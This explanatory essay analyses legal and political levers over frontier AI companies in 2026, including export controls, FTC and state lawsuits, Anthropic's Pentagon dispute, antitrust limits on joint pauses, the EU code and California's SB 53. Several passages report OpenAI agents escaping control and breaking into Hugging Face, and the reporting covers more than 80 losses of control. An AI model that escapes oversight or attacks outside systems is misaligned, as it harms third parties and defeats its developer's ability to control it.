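**Export licences.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. In June 2026 the department's directive on foreign access led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone.

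Export controls have stopped a frontier model faster than any other power in this list. But they are poorly suited to many safety problems, because the law is about foreign access, and an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. Governments are also tempted to use licences to get things that have nothing to do with safety. In August 2025, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

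The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets a president make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders, and collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Biden's October 2023 executive order used the second power to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. This gave companies a legal duty to share some of the information they had promised three months earlier to share voluntarily.

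Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after the duty had lasted about fifteen months. The Act's purpose also limits how it can be used. It clearly allows the government to ask questions and to have its contracts filled before other customers', but a president who used it to make a company redesign or withhold a model would probably have to defend that in court.

### Investigations and lawsuits

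The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices under its founding statute. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that had been secret. The agency started work that summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

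*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Each set of demands ran to 50 pages.

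The FTC can go to court to enforce its demands for records, while an evaluator invited by a company can only ask for them. The FTC can therefore compare a company's public statements with its engineers' messages to each other, which researchers who score promises from published documents can't do. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

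The FTC may struggle to prove that a vague promise deceived anyone, and it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order about the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company breaks that order.

State governments have used similar laws. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and misled customers about its safety, and that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They want penalties, damages and court orders that change how the product works. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

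That last request goes further than anything in the 2026 accord. A judge who agreed that ChatGPT had misled parents could order clearer warnings or stronger protections for teenagers, but might see little connection between the harms in the rest of the lawsuits and a research project inside the company.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls, and that it wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". Its concern about free riding is fair, because a rival with a worse product would gain from a judgment that bound only OpenAI, although the states can sue that rival too.

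The eight states suing OpenAI have reason to expect results. Their suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) gives a much smaller figure, $942 million, for what this kind of consumer-protection case has won from Meta, perhaps because it counts a different case. It also reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, a much larger group than OpenAI faces. Even strong cases can take years, and OpenAI will have released many more models before a judge rules on these.

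### When pressure makes companies less open

Governments can use all these powers for purposes unrelated to safety. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models also raised the question of whether the government was punishing a supplier for its views. Critics worry that companies will tell officials less if they expect this kind of treatment.

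Anthropic made a version of this complaint in its share prospectus, where it warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on AI safety (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its shares to investors, and Curi thinks the agency's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the warning.

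The evidence for that is thin. OpenAI received a subpoena of the same length, people at other companies have had to testify too, and the FTC has said that it will contact more organisations. Companies also include many warnings in their prospectuses because investors can sue over a risk that was left out. The News International notes that such warnings are common, particularly among government contractors. The timing could be coincidence or pressure, and the public record doesn't show which.

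The worry still makes sense even if this investigation is entirely fair, because the threat of a penalty gives a company less reason to keep a safety promise if it expects that it might be punished anyway. Suppose a company expects a 30% chance of a $100 million penalty if it breaks the promise, and no penalty if it keeps it. Keeping the promise then saves it $30 million in expected penalties. If officials dislike the company, and it expects a 25% chance of the same penalty even if it keeps the promise, keeping it saves only $5 million.

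A company's distrust of officials can also change whether it reports bad news. Imagine that a model has broken into an outside system and only its developer knows. If the developer reports the break-in, it expects to spend $20 million on the investigation. If it keeps quiet, it faces a 20% chance of discovery and a $150 million penalty, for an expected cost of $30 million, so it will report. But if it thinks officials will use the report as an excuse to attack it on other matters, doubling the cost of reporting to $40 million, it will keep quiet.

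No public evidence shows that an AI company has hidden an incident for this reason, although a successful cover-up wouldn't leave any. Some events suggest the opposite. Anthropic announced METR's access to its offices and staff in October, while the FTC was investigating the company. Victims can also notice a break-in themselves, which makes silence riskier.

Ending investigations wouldn't help either, because the companies that hide the most would benefit the most. Governments can instead treat prompt reports more leniently than concealment. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to the space agency NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported in time. The regulator can still act on crimes and accidents. An AI version would need an office that companies trusted not to pass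 their reports to political officials, but CAISI's leaders were about to start reporting to the White House.

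## What can AI companies offer, withhold or refuse?

Governments need several things from AI companies that they can't easily get elsewhere, including honest incident reports. Agencies also use the companies' models, and politicians want their data centres and worry about their campaign money. In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department, and the dispute shows how effective this leverage is when a government resists it.

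### Knowledge, investment and the threat to leave

A developer knows things about its model that officials learn only if the company tells them, such as how often its monitors miss a dangerous action. Officials who want a workable rule therefore have to consult the people the rule will restrict. The developer's information advantage shrinks as employees change jobs, outside evaluators publish their findings and investigators demand internal messages.

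Investment gives companies another kind of influence. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans at the White House to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A president who has celebrated such a project will not want it to fail. But a data centre employs far more people during construction than afterwards, and the company cannot move it once it is built, so the company then depends on local officials and utilities for water and power.

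Companies can also keep a product out of a country. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. A company that does this loses sales and helps any competitor that stays.

Moving the headquarters achieves even less. When California considered a safety bill for the largest models in 2024, OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The bill covered developers doing business in California wherever they were based, so a company could have escaped it only by giving up its Californian customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it regulated models according to their size instead of how people use them.

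Companies often add that restraint would help China, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. The strength of this argument depends on what a rule delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a government test takes 30 days. A company that keeps training its next model during the test loses a month of sales but very little of its technical lead. A rule that stopped training for a month would reduce that lead more, and a duty to report break-ins would hardly reduce it at all. The argument is more convincing when a company has given up revenue for the same cause. Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

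### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told the company to drop all such limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, most of which neither side disputes.

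Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

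Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He also objected to surveillance that the law already permits. Even if the government kept a promise to stay within the law, it could buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant and use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

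The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that ban, a firm that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. He did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

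The department starts from the principle that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He later said the company had expected officers to call for permission whenever they needed an exception to its limits. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues more generally that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on.

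Anthropic replied that it couldn't do what Michael feared. Once Claude runs on the department's systems, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The two limits existed only in the contract. Amodei had also told the department that he didn't object to the operation. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can simply decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

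The lawyer's argument is the hardest for the government to answer. Wanting a supplier that sets no conditions is a good reason for the government to choose a different one, but it doesn't explain why the boot maker has to stop using Claude.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

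| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | District court in California struck it down, 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld it 2–1, 25 September |
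| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government five months later. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust the company because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She noted that the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei saying they were "very close" to a contract.

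The D.C. Circuit's majority held that motives don't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing limits on its product does not make a company a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

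Both courts can be right about the statutes, because the two definitions differ, but they can't both be right about why the government acted. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

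Anthropic therefore began December with one designation in force and the other struck down. The Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's systems, but Lin's ruling removed Hegseth's much wider ban on doing business with the company.

### What the refusal cost

Hegseth had other suppliers. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for requesting. But Amodei told his employees that the protections were "safety theater", which would mean that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept only the appearance of limits. Outsiders would need the full contract to judge who was right.

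Replacing Claude still took time, and the department's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days for it. As a hypothetical example, if losing Claude overnight had cost the military $50 million a month until a substitute was ready six months later, the power to cut it off would have been worth $300 million in February. That power would have been worth nothing by September, when the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic refused a contract term but never tried to use this power, and it offered to keep its models available during the switch.

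A new model can make an agency dependent on a company again. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme that uses its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software, and offered government partners access. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using the model. On 17 April, Amodei had discussions with senior White House officials that Lin's order describes as "productive and constructive", seven weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. Lin's injunction had already removed the legal obstacle, but the officials also wanted capabilities that they couldn't easily get from Anthropic's competitors.

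The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's value. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the ban. One partner stopped using Claude for its work on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The chief executive tried to reassure customers in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, by explaining that the formal letter covered only work done directly under the department's contracts.

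These estimates come from a company with a reason to emphasise the harm. The government told the court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin answered that her injunction had protected the company. The injunction came 27 days after the ban, before most of the feared losses could happen, and was probably the main reason Anthropic could bear the financial consequences of refusing. A small start-up might have lost its customers or run out of money for lawyers before it reached a judge.

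The public's reaction helped too, though its effect is harder to measure. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. That support couldn't replace a defence contract, but it may have reassured customers who feared being associated with a company the president had denounced.

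None of this gave Anthropic control over what the military does with AI. Anthropic kept its two limits on Claude, but it couldn't impose them on other companies' models.

### Could companies refuse together?

If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had no alternative supplier. But companies that agree with each other to refuse such work could break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage.

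Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against about a hundred lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. The lawyers had argued that better pay would improve their clients' representation. A court might be more lenient with AI companies that refused on principle, because they wouldn't be asking for more money. But it would still have to consider that competitors had agreed to deny a customer what it wanted.

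A joint pause faces a similar problem. If six companies agree not to release more powerful models before July, they are limiting supply, as cartels do, and customers would have to keep using older products. The companies would answer that the pause prevents accidents. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument from engineers, who defended their profession's ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, and the companies' lawyers could argue that a short pause tied to a specific danger is different.

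Regulators also have reason to suspect joint safety work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a shared research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting this. Members of an AI standards group could similarly delay an expensive protection by agreeing that nobody will adopt it until everybody is ready.

Companies have much more freedom to share information about dangers and write technical standards than to coordinate their releases. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. They could also design a common test of whether a model can break out of its test environment, and each publish their own results. The legal risk rises if they agree not to release any model that fails the test, particularly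 if a small competitor can't afford to run it. The risk is higher still if they simply agree on a release date.

Trump's signature on the 2026 accord doesn't remove that risk. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials gave no immunity to oil companies that had cited the government's encouragement to defend a price scheme. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could grant a narrow exemption for a pause. Competitors can lobby for one together, because American law protects joint petitions to the government, even for arrangements the companies couldn't lawfully make themselves.

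### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their leaders also tried to influence who would write those laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group wants one national set of AI rules instead of different state laws. Meta funded its own groups, which focused on state elections.

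AI companies were divided over regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the largest, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. A critic could argue that Anthropic would gain from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't.

The industry's campaign spending appears to have achieved little. Transformer's November analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

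Win rates are a crude measure of influence. If a group backs twenty candidates and eighteen win, its record looks excellent even if all eighteen would have won without its help. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, which would have improved the record of any group that mostly backed them. Spending can also work before anybody votes. A legislator who expects a rich opponent may quietly drop a bill, and that success would not show up in the election results.

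### Do companies write their own promises?

Companies can influence a voluntary commitment more directly than a law, because the commitment needs their consent. Critics call this capture, meaning that an industry has steered rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Defenders usually reply that only the companies know what is technically possible, so a rule written without them might require a control that doesn't exist.

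The Pentagon dispute gives that defence some support. Michael's memo warned of "backdoors", but nobody in the department explained how they would work. A more knowledgeable agency might have learned before the designation that Anthropic couldn't access its deployed models, instead of conceding this in court.

However, a company's knowledge of which safety measures are possible doesn't entitle it to decide alone how much safety is enough. An engineer at OpenAI may be the best person to say how many of its agents' work sessions a monitor can check each day, but the public should also have a say in whether an unchecked session is an acceptable risk to a hospital's computers.

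The companies' influence on the terms also matters. There is no public sign that Zuckerberg's first draft of the 2026 accord replaced a stricter government text, although it looks bad that he wrote it. The accord's promise on unintended hacking is also demanding. There is stronger evidence that companies changed the secret testing framework, because the White House granted the exemption for A/B tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had requested. Nobody outside the process can check whether the exemption is narrow enough to be harmless.

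Governments can also learn what is feasible without relying on one company's word. Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had publicly met each part of the 2023 promise to protect model weights, so the others would struggle to call any part impossible. Officials could ask each developer separately what a control would cost and how long it would take to install. If one company says two years and a competitor already uses the control, officials learn something neither company would have volunteered. They lose this advantage when companies confer first and submit joint comments, as the three companies did on the testing framework.

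## How can a voluntary promise be given legal force?

A government needs a law that applies to a company's promise before it can make the company use safety controls, even if it knows exactly which controls are feasible. The European Union accepts adherence to a code of practice as evidence that a developer is obeying the AI Act, while California and New York require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Governments can also write a promise into a contract or use older laws that prohibit misleading customers and investors.

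| Route | Example | What somebody must prove | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code counts as evidence of compliance | The EU's code of practice | A breach of the AI Act itself | The European Commission |
| A statute makes companies follow what they publish | California's SB 53 | That the company departed from its own framework | The state attorney general |
| A contract includes the promise | A government purchase of AI services | A breach of a term and, for damages, a loss | The other party |
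| The law bans misleading statements | California's unfair competition law | That a statement was likely to mislead people | Regulators, sometimes customers or investors |

### The European code

The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and secure the models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The Act gives little detail on how developers should meet their duties, so the code of practice provides that detail.

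Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline, and the Commission and the member states approved it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies influenced the text, but none wrote the first draft, whereas Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the 2026 accord.

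The code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a company to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, adds protections, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators, and it sends the AI Office a report on each model.

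The first report of a serious incident is due within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

Much of this repeats what companies promised in Seoul, including the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, but a regulator can now reject the company's reasoning. If a developer sets its threshold so high that no model could reach it, the AI Office can argue that the developer has not reduced the risk as the Act requires.

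The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included 26 companies, such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show that it does so by "alternative adequate means". The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. For example, a company that used only its own staff to test a model would have to explain why they would catch what outsiders might find. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Signatories have a simpler way to show compliance and may get a smaller fine, since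 the Commission takes their commitments into account, but signing doesn't give them immunity.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

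The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Officials also depend on companies to tell them about accidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

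### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on the companies' own standards. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. The company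 can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

The law specifies the subjects a company must address but not how strict its promises must be. One developer might promise to commission an outside test of every new model, while another promises to consider outside tests "where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

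SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments for models it uses internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws differ mainly in reporting and supervision.

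| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of confirming it or having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives routine reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
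| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| Power to write further rules | Limited | Broad |

New York will also charge large developers for the new office's running costs, a source of funding that CAISI lacks. The department already has long experience enforcing cybersecurity rules.

SB 53's penalties are low for companies of this size. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The penalty clause, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), names only large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. If a large developer could earn $150 million by releasing a model a month early, as in the invented example at the start,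 a $1 million penalty would not stop it even if the state were certain to find out.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They see the law as a way to collect evidence while the technology changes quickly, with public bodies checking the companies' claims, but they also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

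SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model's deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have applied either. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

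The federal government could still block or override both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that they could be prime targets under Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Congress could also override them by statute. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development.

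### Promises in contracts

A contract can be much more specific than a statute. An agency buying an AI service could require the developer to report any break-in within two days, and refuse to pay if it doesn't. To win damages, the agency would have to show that the contract contained this term, that the company broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. The last requirement is a problem for safety promises, because if a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the agency may have lost very little. A careful drafter would therefore set the payment for a breach in advance or include a right to cancel.

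The False Claims Act strengthens federal contracts. A contractor that knowingly asks for payment while hiding its failure to meet an important condition can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Justice Department has used the law against contractors over weak cybersecurity. In 2025, the defence contractor Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle such a case, without admitting liability.

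A government can also get a binding promise when a company needs its consent. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its October 2025 restructuring. One of Delaware's conditions was that a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board would keep the power to halt a model's release. The 2026 accord does not require that much of any board committee.

The weakness of contracts is that outsiders usually can't enforce them. If a model damages a hospital's computers, the hospital generally can't sue over a promise the developer made to the Pentagon. The Pentagon itself could overlook the breach because it needs the model.

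### Misleading customers

Consumer protection law applies even to promises that no government negotiated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something important enough to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be deceptive under this test, but "Outside experts test every model before release" would be deceptive if the company had released a model without that testing.

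A settlement without a fine can still lead to a large penalty later if the company violates the order that comes with it. Facebook paid no fine when it settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises, but it accepted an order in 2012 about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

California is trying to apply similar law to AI safety. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face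 told it about the attack.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. Companies have no general duty to tell customers everything, but Bonta's case will be stronger if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full count, or if the other incidents contradict what it said about oversight. Unlike a private plaintiff under the same law, he doesn't have to show that a particular customer believed OpenAI and lost money.

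The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each misleading message to a customer is a violation, 400 messages would be enough to reach SB 53's $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that large because the company had sent so many deceptive communications.

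The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so one could also be brought against a company that made no promises. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interfered with rights the public shares, and a court could then order the company to remove the danger. The claim is also harder to argue, since the attack lasted two and a half days and OpenAI says it has since tightened its testing.

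This may have become easier for other states. New York's attorney general, for example, can now act against "unfair" and "abusive" business practices as well as deceptive ones, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*.

### Misleading investors

Anthropic took on further duties when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus and regular reports must not contain false statements or half-truths about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may be allowed to say nothing about its testing, but if it says that it tests every model, it can't leave out a model that it didn't test.

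Warnings can also be misleading. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose a flaw that had exposed users' data, while its reports to investors described security problems as something that might happen. An appeals court let the investors' case go ahead, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI company would take the same risk if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test when one already had.

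Investors must prove different things depending on where the statement appeared. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over an important falsehood in the offering documents without showing that the company knew it was false. For later statements, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that the truth caused a loss when it came out.

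Suppose a company sells shares at $100 and they rise to $130. It then emerges that the company never ran the safety tests described in its prospectus, and the price drops to $110. An investor who bought at $100 and still holds the shares has no damages under the rule for offering documents, because the shares are worth more than the offering price. An investor who bought at $130 has lost $20 a share but can't recover it under that rule, and would need to prove knowledge or recklessness under the other rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, can sue without proving that any investor lost money.

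Securities law protects people who buy shares, so it fits safety promises badly. If a company breaks a promise, launches early and makes a lot of money, its investors may be pleased. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, but in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they do so. Securities law is most useful for forcing disclosure, because executives who sign a public report have a personal reason to check whether its safety section is true.

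### Senator Warner's bill

None of these laws guarantees the US government access to a model before its public release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an AI Safety Board bill that would require developers to give the government access 45 days before release. The review in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. The bill would also require developers to report incidents within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours.

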